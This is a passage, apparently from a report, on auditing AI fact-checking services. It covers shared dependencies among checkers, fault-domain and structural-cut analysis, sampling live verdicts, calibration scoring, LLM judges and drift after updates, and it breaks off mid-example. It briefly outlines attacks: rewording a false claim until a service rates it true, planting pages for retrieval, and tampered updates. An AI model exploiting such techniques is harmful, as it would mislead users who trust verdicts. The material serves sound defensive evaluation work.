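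The list should also include what the model memorised in training. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) tests models by removing the facts that support a verdict and asking for the verdict again. A model that relied on the evidence should change its verdict, but current models often kept it. A correct verdict can therefore come with a citation that played no part in producing it, and a better search index will not necessarily fix an error that the model has memorised. An auditor can test other parts of the service the same way, by removing one and checking which verdicts change.

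*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports the opposite experiment, which replaced the results of an automatic search with evidence picked out by human annotators. With the same models, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points. The search simply matched words, but a more elaborate agent that searched repeatedly also did far worse than the models did with the hand-picked evidence. On one set of climate claims, the models did better with no evidence than with what the search had found. Search can clearly spoil verdicts on its own, even if some verdicts never really depended on it.

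### Wrong, missing or hostile

The answers for a typical service might look like this:

| Part | Wrong | Missing | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Misreads good evidence or repeats a false memory | No verdicts | Favours one side on chosen topics |
| Instructions | Many verdicts lean the same way | Model falls back on habits from training | Someone slants verdicts with a short edit |
| Search index | Returns an old report for a new event | Model answers from memory | Hides or promotes certain sites |
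| Source documents | One false report supports many verdicts | Search returns something merely similar | Someone writes pages for the service to find |
| Human fact-checks | Service repeats the fact-checker's error | Service has to judge raw material alone | A fake fact-checking site supplies verdicts |
| Hosting | Users get outdated answers | Service goes down | An intruder alters answers |
| Update channel | Installs a faulty model | Known errors stay in place | Installs a model that someone has tampered with |
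| Operator | Trusts the wrong sources | Nobody corrects errors | Changes verdicts for its own ends |

Users don't always notice when part of a service fails. A hosting failure produces an error message, but if the search fails, the model may answer from memory in the same confident prose as usual.

For the other two columns, Yajima and colleagues list 32 risks, 17 from normal use and 15 from attacks. They sort these into risk factors, the hazardous situations those factors lead to, and the resulting harms. In normal use, for instance, a model invents a fact, the system rates a false claim true, and users who trust the verdict spread the claim. An attack can end the same way, but it starts with malicious input, tampering with evidence on the web, or an attack on the AI model itself. Apart from these three starting points, the attack risks are all hazardous situations and harms that normal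 use can also produce, so users cannot tell from a wrong verdict whether an attack caused it.

Attacks still need a separate estimate, because an attacker chooses the claim and can try again. In Yajima and colleagues' example, someone keeps rewording the false claim that an earthquake was man-made until the service rates it true, then posts the verdict as an endorsement. If each rewording had an independent 1% chance of succeeding, a hundred attempts would produce at least one "true" verdict 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), so an error rate that is tolerable for ordinary users gives little protection against repeated attempts.

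The taxonomy's three causes of attack don't include the operator, a gap that matters to buyers and regulators. The operator may be missing because Yajima and colleagues wrote for developers. They also adapted their list from an earlier list of 20 generative AI risks, and they acknowledge that theirs could omit risks missing from the earlier one.

### Marking what separate checkers share

An outsider might try to tell whether two services share a search index by comparing the pages they cite. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) reports such a comparison for ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity. Of the 528 pages that the four cited on one day in June, 96.4% appeared in only one service's answers, and none appeared in all four. Even when whole websites were counted instead of pages, 89% appeared in only one service's answers.

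Two services that cite different pages may not be independent, because they could use the same index and the pages could repeat the same press release. A single service's citations can differ almost as much from one answer to the next. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that when ChatGPT received the same question twice on the same day, only 15% of all the pages it cited appeared in both answers. Gemini searches through Google, yet 93% of the pages it cited were missing from the top few dozen Google results for its own queries. An auditor should ask the operator which index it uses and, for claims that matter, trace the cited pages back to whoever first reported the fact.

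### Fault domains and the structural cut

After marking the shared parts, the auditor works out how many of them would have to fail before a panel of checkers gave a wrong verdict. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) defines a measure of this for AI agents that vote on risky changes to computer systems, such as deleting a database, but it applies to any panel with a voting rule.

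An epistemic fault domain is the set of checkers that one upstream fault can reach. The structural cut is the smallest number of root faults that can together reach enough checkers to decide the verdict. If *m* checkers must agree, and D(c) is the domain of a fault c, then

cut = the size of the smallest set of faults C for which |⋃ D(c), c in C| ≥ m.

Each checker can also fail by itself, so the list of faults includes one private fault per checker, and the cut is at most *m*.

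Suppose a newsroom has five checkers and publishes a verdict when three agree. If three of them use the same search index, a fault in that index can decide the verdict by itself, so the cut is one. Now suppose that only two use the index, and the other three use a newspaper archive, official data and a desk of human researchers respectively. A fault in the index then affects only two checkers, so one of the other sources must also fail to produce a wrong verdict, and the cut is two.

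He and Yu prove that a panel of any size can have a cut of one, since a hundred checkers can all read the same false page. They also prove that adding voters cannot raise the cut if the number of votes needed stays the same, because any group that could decide the verdict before can still decide it. Adding voters can even lower the cut. If the newsroom with a cut of two adds two more checkers that use the shared index, four checkers will depend on that index, and the cut will fall to one.

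Raising the threshold along with the number of checkers can help. In the newsroom example, three of five checkers share an index. If the newsroom adds two checkers with separate sources and requires four votes out of seven, a failure in the index alone no longer affects enough checkers to swing the vote, and the cut rises to two.

A higher threshold also makes it easier to block a correct verdict. If all five checkers must agree, one bad source can stop publication. He and Yu treat refusal as the safe outcome, which makes sense when deciding whether to delete a database but less sense when a verification service fails to confirm a genuine flood warning. The auditor should therefore also count the faults needed to block a true verdict. If three of five votes are required, it takes three wrong checkers to block a true verdict, the same number as to approve a false one.

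The evidence for these claims comes from proofs and simulations, with no field data. In simulated panels of five reviewers, where three had to approve, a fault that reached every reviewer led to an unsafe approval in all 450 trials. A fault that reached two reviewers did so in 52 trials, and a fault that reached only one reviewer did so in a single trial.

Another simulation compared changing the models with changing the evidence. An action passed if two of three reviewers approved it. When the reviewers shared faulty evidence, they passed 97.3% of unsafe actions using the same model and 96.8% using three different models. Giving them separate evidence cut the figure to 6.7%, whether or not the models differed. These results are weak evidence about real models, because the simulated reviewers failed at preset rates and He and Yu left faults common to a model family out of the comparison.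 This method cannot show whether real models from different developers make the same mistakes, which is a statistical question. He and Yu have prepared 120 tasks for testing real models but report no results from them.

The cut also doesn't measure how likely the faults are. A panel with a cut of one may be safer than a panel with a cut of two if its single fault is very rare and the other panel's two faults happen every week.

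### Ranking by reach and time

Yajima and colleagues leave estimating the size of each risk to future work, because its likelihood depends on how a particular system is built. An auditor can make a rough first estimate by multiplying the number of verdicts that pass through a part each day, the share that a fault would spoil, and the number of days before anyone would notice.

Suppose a service gives 100,000 verdicts a day. A hosting failure stops all of them, but someone notices within the hour, so about 4,000 verdicts go missing and nobody is misled. A careless edit to the instructions that makes 2% of verdicts wrong produces 120,000 wrong verdicts over 60 days. A false source document that affects only 50 verdicts a day produces nearly 55,000 over three years. The two less noticeable faults do far more damage than the outage, but engineers usually have alarms only for the outage.

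The time is the hardest number to estimate, though past cases such as the Seigenthaler hoax and the "Brazilian aardvark" suggest it ranges from months to years. The auditor should also move a part up the list if its faults could affect urgent claims about health or safety, since the multiplication gives all wrong verdicts equal weight.

### How far AI services lean on human fact-checkers

Published fact-checks rank high for both reach and time, because many services can find the same ones and nobody is alerted when a fact-check that would have corrected a verdict never appears.

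The British charity Full Fact (2026) tested this dependence by asking chatbots about false claims before and after it published its own articles on them. In the five months from February, it recorded 39 major errors. Before publication, for example, ChatGPT, Grok and two versions of Gemini accepted an AI-generated image of Earth as a real picture from the Artemis II moon mission. Afterwards, only the two Gemini versions were still recorded as making this error. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash had all accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant, and only Grok still did after publication. Four models had given the wrong date for a video of a London march, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro still did.

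On those three claims, the number of wrong answers fell from eleven to four. Some of the corrected answers cited Full Fact's article, which is fairly direct evidence that the correction came from it. The cause of the other corrections is less certain, because other outlets may have covered the claim in the meantime and a chatbot can change its answer without any new evidence. OpenAI and Google objected to Full Fact's use of the programming interface, which can behave differently from the public app, and to the age of some models. The test also covers only claims that Full Fact chose to investigate. The results are good evidence that a published fact-check can correct several services at once, but weaker evidence of how often such corrections are needed.

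*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured the dependence on a larger scale. The study gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims that the American site PolitiFact had already rated on its six-point scale. OpenAI's search models linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 44% to 59% of their answers. When DeVerna and colleagues supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, scores on a measure that weights the six ratings equally rose by 233% on average. Each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among those supplied in at least 96% of cases, so the models were mostly copying an answer. Someone who tests a service on old, well-known claims may, without realising it, also be measuring how well it copies published verdicts.

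Human fact-checkers can also shape a service's methods. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) presents a system that gives AI agents the news agency AFP's guidelines on matters such as how to search for images and when to compare independent sources. A blind spot in those guidelines could affect how the system checks claims that AFP never looked at.

Even Community Notes may not provide a separate check. Meta has begun testing its own version in 16 Latin American countries, as a step towards replacing the fact-checking organisations it pays there. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its moderation, objected that the notes often rely on fact-checking, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The article gives no figure for how often, and it comes from AFP, which takes part in the programme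 that Meta may end. If the board is right, ending the programme would also weaken the notes meant to replace it.

Many of the organisations behind these fact-checks are under financial strain. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) surveyed 141 organisations and found that 76% considered themselves financially vulnerable or in crisis and 38.3% had cut staff. Meta's programme supplied 34.3% of their revenue on average. Dozens of fact-checkers that look independent to readers therefore share a funder, and one decision by Meta could shrink many of them at once.

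If fact-checking organisations shrink, the services will go on giving verdicts, with fewer fact-checks to correct them. The gaps would probably appear first on topics that fact-checkers drop. In one year, the share of organisations covering climate science fell from 75.2% to 55.5%, and the share covering historical claims fell from 59.9% to 40.1%, though the survey could not show whether money was the reason. Several services would lose the same evidence at the same time, so comparing their verdicts would not reveal the loss.

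*2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects in June, down from a peak of 464 in 2024 but still more than twice the number of ten years ago. Access to their articles could disappear faster than the organisations themselves. Only 2.9% of organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network's survey had a formal agreement with an AI company, and 14.6% already blocked AI companies' web crawlers. An operator whose service depends on these articles usually has no contract that would keep them available.

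### Dependencies that nobody listed

The method finds only the dependencies that someone thought to list. He and Yu give the example of two reviewers who must both approve an action and who use different data services. The cut on that map is two. If both data services query the same database, the cut is one, but an auditor who doesn't know about the database will still calculate two. Discovering more shared ancestry can only lower the cut or leave it unchanged, so a cut calculated from an incomplete map is either right or too high.

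He and Yu recommend treating unknown paths as shared. This is prudent, but outsiders cannot inspect the training data and search systems of commercial chatbots, so an auditor who applied the rule strictly would assign almost any panel of them a cut of one. The rule would then not help a buyer choose between panels, though it would give the buyer a reason to demand disclosure from the operators.

Shared mistakes can reveal dependencies missing from the map. When four models from three companies accept the same fake picture of Earth, the auditor has reason to look for a common source, as Babbage did with his tables. There may not be one, because a convincing fake can fool separate checkers, just as the people who independently computed χ Cephei's position all made the same mistake.

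## Testing whether the verdicts are right

Meta-evaluation means testing a verification service to measure how often, where and in which direction it errs. A map of the service's parts can show where errors might enter, but not how often they lead to wrong verdicts. In outline, an auditor draws a random sample of verdicts that real users received, asks people to judge the same claims without seeing the service's answers, and compares the two sets of verdicts.

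### Drawing the sample

Many published tests start from a list of false claims. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested eleven chatbots on ten false claims from the news and found that the chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time. This is a fair warning, but a chatbot that rejected every claim would have scored perfectly, and ten well-known falsehoods are a poor sample of what users ask about.

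A random sample of live verdicts avoids both problems. Anyone can draw one on X, because Grok answers in public. ChatGPT conversations are private, so an auditor needs the operator's logs and should draw the sample themselves, because the operator could leave out embarrassing verdicts.

Collecting posts quickly also helps. Wack and Warren sampled queries from January and February 2026 but collected the posts in August, by which time 11.5% of the posts had disappeared or become private. They recovered Grok's reply to only 75.3% of the queries. If people delete false posts more readily than true ones, the surviving sample no longer represents what users asked about.

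Suppose an auditor draws 400 verdicts and finds 92% of them right. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 400) ≈ 0.027,

or 2.7 percentage points either way, so the true figure probably lies between 89% and 95%. Halving the margin takes four times as many verdicts.

A sample of 400 cases is large enough to estimate the error rate of the whole service, but it is nearly useless for rare topics. A topic that makes up 2% of traffic, such as vaccine safety, supplies about eight of the 400 cases. A service that is wrong on 30% of vaccine claims would still get all eight right about 6% of the time (0.7⁸). The auditor can fix this by oversampling, which means drawing extra cases from rare topics and then weighting each topic by its share of traffic. If the auditor finds that 20% of 200 vaccine verdicts and 7.8% of 400 verdicts on other topics are wrong, the overall error rate is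 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 7.8%, or about 8%. Pooling the 600 cases without weighting would give almost 12%.

The margin also assumes that the cases are independent. When hundreds of people ask about the same viral video, all the answers belong in the population because users received them, but they amount to far fewer than hundreds of separate tests.

### Judging without seeing the answer

The judges should get the claim, its date and any image that came with it, but not the service's verdict or sources. Seeing these would make a judge more likely to agree with the service, because the verdict suggests a conclusion and the sources suggest where to start looking. Two judges should assess each claim separately so that the auditor can see how often they differ.

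Testers should also record both what is true, as far as anyone now knows, and what the evidence supported when the user asked. If proof of a rumour turns up a week after it appears, a service that called it unproven on the first day made no mistake, while one that declared it true without evidence was right only by luck.

Somebody then has to decide what verdict the service gave, which can be hard because the answers are in prose. For Wack and Warren, two people sorted the same 100 Grok replies into true, false, mixed and declined, and they agreed on 84%. The AI model that did most of the sorting agreed with each of them on 74%. Nearly all the disagreements were over whether a reply was clear or mixed. When both people saw a clear verdict, they agreed on what it was 99% of the time.

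The auditor needs a rule for scoring abstentions, cases in which the service declines to give a verdict because the evidence is too weak, and another for mixed verdicts. If a service gives clear verdicts on 800 of 1,000 claims and gets 760 right, it is right on 95% of its verdicts but 76% of all the claims. An operator will naturally advertise the 95%, and could raise it by declining more hard questions. Publishing both figures makes this selective answering visible.

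### What a flag is worth

A single accuracy figure also hides the difference between missing a falsehood and wrongly flagging a truth. How much a flag is worth depends on the base rate, the share of claims that are false to begin with. Take a checker that catches 90% of falsehoods and wrongly flags 5% of truths, and give it 1,000 claims:

| | 100 claims false | 500 claims false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims it flags | 90 | 450 |
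| True claims it flags | 45 | 25 |
| Share of flags that are mistaken | 33% | 5% |
| Share of unflagged claims that are false | 1% | 10% |

The checker is the same in both columns. When only a tenth of the claims are false, a third of its 135 flags are mistaken. When half are false, its flags are much more reliable, but the claims it doesn't flag are more likely to be false. An operator who tests on an even mix of true and false claims and then runs the service on ordinary news articles, most of which are accurate, will flag far more accurate articles than the test suggested.

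The even mix of true and false claims may be about right for questions to Grok. Grok rated the claim true in 51.4% of its clear verdicts, and that share falls only to 50.2% when Wack and Warren use Perplexity's judgements on a sample of 600 queries as the reference. But both figures depend on AI services, the kind of system that the base rate is supposed to help evaluate.

Wack and Warren calculated that 39 professional organisations rated as true only 8% of the claims they checked, because fact-checkers mostly pick claims they suspect. A service that answered "not true" to everything would match about 92% of those ratings. A test built from fact-checkers' archives therefore needs added true claims from elsewhere, preferably ones that people doubted.

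Wrong verdicts harm readers' judgment. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) describes an experiment in which people saw political headlines with an AI model's verdicts. The model identified 90% of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while human fact-checks did. People believed true headlines less when the model had mislabelled them as false, and believed false headlines more when the model was unsure. The model is several generations old and a newer one would mislabel fewer headlines, but there is little reason to think readers have become better at resisting the remaining mistakes.

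### Scoring confidence

A service that is wrong and says it is unsure does less damage than one that is wrong and certain. If it states a probability, the auditor can compare stated confidence with outcomes using the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of claims, pᵢ is the probability the service gave that claim i is true, and oᵢ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A perfect score is 0. Suppose a service gives each of ten claims a 90% chance of being true, and seven are true. Its score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25, the same as if it had given every claim 50%. If it had given each claim 70%, it would have scored 0.21. The service was right that the claims were more likely to be true than false, but its overconfidence cancelled the benefit to its score.

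The score mixes calibration with the ability to separate true claims from false ones. A service is calibrated if, for example, claims it gives a 70% chance turn out true about 70% of the time. A service that gives every claim a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated if half the claims are true, but it doesn't help anyone tell which ones are. The auditor should therefore also group the verdicts by stated confidence and report how many in each group were right.

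Chatbots usually express confidence in words. An auditor can group verdicts by the wording used, such as "almost certainly", "likely" or "possibly", and count how often the verdicts in each group were right. Asking the model for a percentage afterwards is easier, but users never saw that percentage.

### Grok and Perplexity against human fact-checkers

The largest study of verdicts in everyday use is *@Grok Is This True?*, in which Renault, Mosleh and Rand analysed 1,671,841 English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. In the remaining third or so, at least one gave an intermediate rating.

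The strong disagreements set a minimum for the bots' average error rate, even without a human judge. If the two bots assessed the same claim, one of them must have been wrong on each of those posts, so their error rates on the shared posts must average at least 6.8%. The real average is presumably higher, because the bots can also agree on a wrong verdict.

Professional fact-checkers then rated 100 posts. Grok's ratings matched theirs 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, both significantly below the 64.0% rate at which the fact-checkers matched one another. Versions of Grok accessed through its programming interface (API) for software developers matched the fact-checkers more often, at a rate not significantly different from 64.0%. With only 100 posts, however, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

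A revised version of the study from September 2026 counts 1,555,275 requests and uses 188 posts. In that version, Wack and Warren report that Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. The gap has shrunk from nearly ten points to less than two, partly because the fact-checkers agreed with each other less. Samples of one or two hundred posts are weak support for treating the first result as proof that Grok is worse than professionals, or the second as proof that it is as good.

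Renault, Mosleh and Rand also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the bots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Participants' responses depended on their party when they knew a verdict came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. The gain in accuracy is a better result than the headline experiment found, but the two are compatible if readers tend to move towards whatever verdict they see, because the benefit then depends on how often the verdict is right.

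Both bots in the study were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. That alone does not establish bias, and earlier work with professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters found the same pattern. Suppose 30% of one side's claims are false and 15% of the other's. The checker from the table, with the same error rates for both sides, would flag about 305 of every 1,000 claims from the first side and 178 from the second. The auditor should compare how often the service wrongly flags true claims from each side and how often it misses false ones.

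### Why agreement with people is not accuracy

Fact-checkers who agree with one another on 64% of posts cannot all be right on the rest, which limits what any comparison with them can show. If each fact-checker is right on 80% of yes-or-no claims and their errors are independent, two of them will agree on 68% of claims (0.8² + 0.2²). A service that was always right would agree with any one of them on only 80% of claims and would seem to be wrong on the other 20%. It would score lower than a service that copied one fact-checker's published answers, which would agree with that person every time but be right on only 80% of claims.

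Copying is a practical worry. ASL19 counted 560 Grok replies, in 17 languages, that mentioned the fact-checking outlet Factnameh during the 40 days of the 2026 Middle East war, including 214 on the second day. Using Factnameh's work probably improved those replies, but scoring them against its conclusions would mostly measure copying, as with the PolitiFact claims.

To measure judgement instead of retrieval, the auditor has to ask the service about claims whose answers are not yet public. The auditor can ask before anyone publishes a fact-check, as Full Fact did, or commission new investigations and keep the results private until the test is over. The live sample is still the right test of what users receive, including copied answers, so a careful auditor would report results separately for claims with and without a published fact-check.

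### One fake airport, 312 answers

In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport drew more than 6.8 million views on X. Users tagged Grok under the video 353 times, and it replied 312 times. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* compared the replies and found that they switched between denying and confirming the damage, sometimes within a minute. Some placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and some quoted text that was not in the video.

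Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31% of Grok's replies said the footage showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. The figure was 34% including replies that accepted the damage but placed it at another airport. The earliest sign of the note is from 2:39 p.m., and Grok was citing it by 2:40. Grok went on to cite the note 67 times, though a few later replies still called the video real.

An auditor who asked Grok this question once, before the note, had roughly a two-in-three chance of getting an answer that did not vouch for the footage, and might have recorded a success. Asking five times would have had about an 87% chance of exposing the problem, if the replies were independent. A service has some chance of getting a claim wrong each time it is asked, and a test that asks only once can miss the error even when that chance is large.

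DFRLab picked its examples because they were striking, so the 31% is weak evidence about Grok's other answers. It collected about 450,000 Grok posts from four days in English, Arabic and Spanish. Nearly 130,000 of these concerned the conflict, but DFRLab did not estimate an error rate for them. More than 80% of the collection was in English and about 10% was in Arabic. A simple random sample of 400 would therefore contain about 40 Arabic answers, and if 92% of those were accurate, the margin of error would be more than eight percentage points. Less common languages therefore need oversampling as much as topics do.

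Some later tests are more encouraging. NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots on falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. Full Fact reported 39 major errors but not the number of questions asked, so the error rate cannot be calculated.

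### Testing the version people use

Google objected to Full Fact's use of the API and said that when it retested the same claims on the Gemini website, "they were consistently debunked". By then, Full Fact's articles on the claims were online, so the retest cannot show how the website would have answered users on the day each rumour spread.

Google's objection to the API still applies. The public product can have different instructions, a different search tool and a cheaper model. If Google is right, Gemini does worse through the API than in the public product. Renault, Mosleh and Rand found the reverse for Grok, with the API outperforming the bot that people tag. Because the direction of the difference varies, an auditor cannot test one version and adjust the result for the other.

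A random sample of live verdicts automatically reflects how people use the service. An auditor without access to live verdicts should use ordinary accounts in the ordinary app, and attach the image or video where a user would. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had supplied links to social media posts instead of the underlying files. That difference could plausibly affect a verdict on whether a picture is genuine.

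### Who checks the evaluator?

Human judgement is slow and expensive, so evaluators increasingly use AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most of these evaluations either take the judge's grades as the truth or apply rough corrections. Testing a verification service this way therefore depends on whether the judge is right.

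If the auditor knows the judge's error rates, part of the problem has an exact solution. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, revive a formula from medical screening. Let *a* be the share of right verdicts that the judge accepts and *r* the share of wrong verdicts that it rejects. Then

true accuracy = (judge's score + r − 1) / (a + r − 1).

In their example, a judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. It would understate the accuracy of a service that is right 92% of the time, scoring it 85.2%, and overstate that of a service that is right half the time, scoring it 60%. Applying the formula to the 85.2% score gives back the true 92%.

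The auditor can only learn *a* and *r* from a set of verdicts that people have graded as well, which raises the question of how much human work the judge really saves. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a discouraging answer. The best possible method of combining human and AI grades multiplies the value of the human ones by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²),

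where ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the truth. If the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the service is right, and is at least as good as a coin toss, then ρ² cannot exceed one half. The multiplier is then at most two, however many AI grades the auditor collects.

It is often lower. In the example, the judge agrees with the truth 88% of the time, slightly less than the service's 92%, and ρ² is 0.21. Two hundred human judgements plus unlimited AI grades therefore give about the same precision as 253 human judgements alone, which narrows the margin of error from 3.8 percentage points to 3.3.

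Dorner and colleagues also showed that a judge with a high rate of agreement can still rank services incorrectly. A judge that is right about 95% of answers could score one service five points too high and another five points too low, so it cannot reliably rank services less than ten points apart. In an extreme case, the ranking reverses completely. This happens on yes-or-no questions when every service gets right everything the judge gets right, plus some questions the judge gets wrong. The judge marks these additional correct answers wrong, so the best service comes last.

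If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the service, the limit on the gain rises from twofold to fourfold. The proof assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. This is usually true of verification, because judging a verdict on a claim means checking the claim. It is not true when the judge has evidence the service lacked, such as a court record published a month later. AI judges are therefore most useful for grading old verdicts with hindsight. The experiments used models from 2024 and earlier, and the largest gains came when strong models graded a much weaker one, but the theorem does not depend on the generation of the models.

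Judges have tastes as well as error rates. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen and found a strong preference for longer answers in cheap models and none in the most capable. It also proves that the judge's comparisons alone cannot separate such a preference from a real difference in quality, whereas a few trusted human labels can reveal it. (Adding judges from other developers helps only if they make different mistakes, which is a problem for panels of models generally.)

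Human judges need checking too. Dorner and colleagues note that the limits they describe apply equally to poorly instructed crowdworkers, and Britannica complained that nobody had verified the criticisms made by *Nature*'s reviewers. But if every evaluator needs another evaluator, the checking never ends.

In practice, the checking can end at claims that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Sang settled the logarithm of 52943 by adding two other logarithms. A verification service can use vote counts, share prices or the dates of laws in the same way. The auditor can mix a few dozen such claims into the sample without telling the judges which they are, and measure how often the judges get them wrong. This works less well for messier claims, on which judges presumably make more mistakes. Publishing the sampled claims with the judges' reasons at least lets critics look for those mistakes, as Britannica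 did.

### Good scores from unreliable services

Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, and a search tool can find them in seconds. The service can then pass by recalling or looking up the answers. Leakage is hard to rule out, but it does not guarantee a good score. The PolitiFact claims that DeVerna and colleagues used go back 18 years, and many of the published ratings may well have been in the models' training data. Even so, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, models without search scored about 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1, and giving them time to reason added 0.06 on average. The scores were low partly because models lost credit on the six-point scale for confusing "false" with "mostly false".

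An operator can also improve a score without improving the service, sometimes unintentionally. If a well-known test consists of viral falsehoods, training the model to be suspicious of viral claims will raise its score but also make it reject true viral claims more often. Retesting only the old mistakes can similarly miss new ones. Full Fact found that Grok had wrongly attributed a remark to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After the fact-check came out, Grok corrected the attribution but then denied that Mamdani was the mayor.

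*Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests changing the evaluation methods from time to time so that nobody can optimise for one of them. Scores from different years are then no longer comparable, so an auditor will also want a fixed set of claims for comparing successive versions of the service.

The same proposal includes swap tests, which Forethought calls flip tests. The tester writes two versions of a case that differ only in which party, company or ideology is involved, and checks whether the verdict changes. For example, the two versions might describe the same accounting irregularity at the service's operator and at a rival. The tester can also vary what the user appears to believe, to see whether the service tells people what they want to hear. Swap tests are easy to run and hard to dispute because the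 tester only has to check that the verdicts are consistent, without knowing the correct answer.

Swapping the names in a real claim usually makes a true statement false, so a good service should change its verdict. A name-swap test therefore has to use fictional cases, or the tester has to supply all the evidence. Even then, a service can treat both versions alike and be wrong about both.

Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) offers a partly political answer to the regress. Many people will not trust an evaluator from the other side, however good its methods, so the essay proposes several technically competent institutions with different political affiliations. They would publish what share of an AI system's statements they consider clearly true, debatable or clearly false, and whether the system contradicts itself when talking to different audiences. The essay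 also suggests testing whether people answer questions on a topic better or worse after discussing it with the AI, which could catch a service that misleads through emphasis while every sentence is accurate.

These are design proposals, and Forethought reports no trial of them. Rival evaluators might publish conflicting scores, leaving each camp to believe its own. This is less likely if they all have to grade the same random sample. Agreement between evaluators with opposed leanings would then be fairly strong evidence, and readers could examine the particular claims on which the evaluators disagree.

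### Claims with no settled answer

The judges will be unable to settle some claims in any random sample. The facts may not be known yet, experts may disagree, or the claim may depend on a word such as "crisis" that people use differently. DFRLab came across one such claim in June 2025, a rumour that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. In more than 170 replies, Grok consistently said that it could not verify the rumour, which is about the best answer a service could have given.

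An auditor can return to unfinished news stories later and score the service's stated confidence against what happened. For disputes that will not resolve, the auditor has to check questions that can be answered: whether the service described the disagreement fairly, whether its sources support what it attributed to them, and whether its verdict survives a swap test.

A service's mixed verdicts are a poor guide to which claims belong in this group. Perplexity gave definite verdicts on 167 of the sampled claims that Grok had rated mixed, and rated 100 of them accurate. Perplexity may have given some of these verdicts without enough evidence, but Grok probably also gave mixed verdicts on claims it could have confirmed.

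The judges should therefore decide which claims are unsettled before they see any verdict, and the auditor should publish how many there were. If 60 of the 400 claims are unsettled and the service was right on 92% of the other 340, its accuracy over the whole sample would be 78% if all 60 count as wrong and 93% if they all count as right.

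## Detecting drift after updates

An accuracy figure applies only to the version of the service that the auditor tested. Operators keep changing their models, instructions and search tools, so a good score in March is weak evidence of accuracy in May unless someone checks what changed in between. Drift is a change in verdicts caused by a change in the service's standard. Verdicts can also change without drift, because the world or the evidence changed or because answers vary at random between tries.

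### One weekly payment, four kinds of change

Asylum seekers in Britain whose accommodation includes meals have received £9.95 a week since June 2025. Stirling Council's website continued to list an outdated figure of £8.86, according to Full Fact's *Scottish council corrects outdated asylum seeker support figure* (2026). Suppose people keep asking a verification service whether the payment is £8.86.

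A verification service's verdict can change for four reasons. Suppose the service is checking whether a council offers a certain payment. If it answers "true" in May 2025 and "false" that July because the payment has ended, the world has changed and both verdicts are right. If its search then finds a council page that still lists the payment and it answers "true" again, the evidence has changed, although the payment has not. If it reads the same pages ten times and answers "false" nine times, the odd answer is random. If a new version reads those same pages and now usually answers "true" because it gives more weight to official websites, the service's standard has changed.

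A standard can also improve, for example when a new model reads statistics more carefully. That still counts as drift, and the operator should announce it, because verdicts from before and after the update are no longer comparable.

### Repeating questions and freezing the evidence

Randomness is the easiest cause of differing answers to test for, since the auditor only has to ask again. If a service answers "false" 80% of the time and "true" 20% of the time, two single answers will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) even if the service hasn't changed. An auditor who asks each question once before an update and once after it will mistake many of these random differences for drift.

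*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on 1,506 opinion-poll questions. The two versions gave different opinions 27% of the time. When each version answered the questions twice, its answers changed 2.8% of the time for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so randomness explains only a small part of the 27%.

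Some AI answers change much less over time than others. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) repeated identical questions about software products over roughly 52 days. In 183 cases, a brand had appeared in either all or none of twelve earlier answers to a question. At the end, 178 of these cases were unchanged and none had reversed. The changes were mostly among brands that had appeared in only some answers. Recommending software differs from judging claims, but the result suggests that an auditor should worry more when a unanimous verdict reverses than when a mixed one shifts.

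To separate changed evidence from a changed standard, the auditor saves the pages that the search returned before the update and gives them to both versions. Suppose each version judges the £8.86 claim 20 times with each set of pages:

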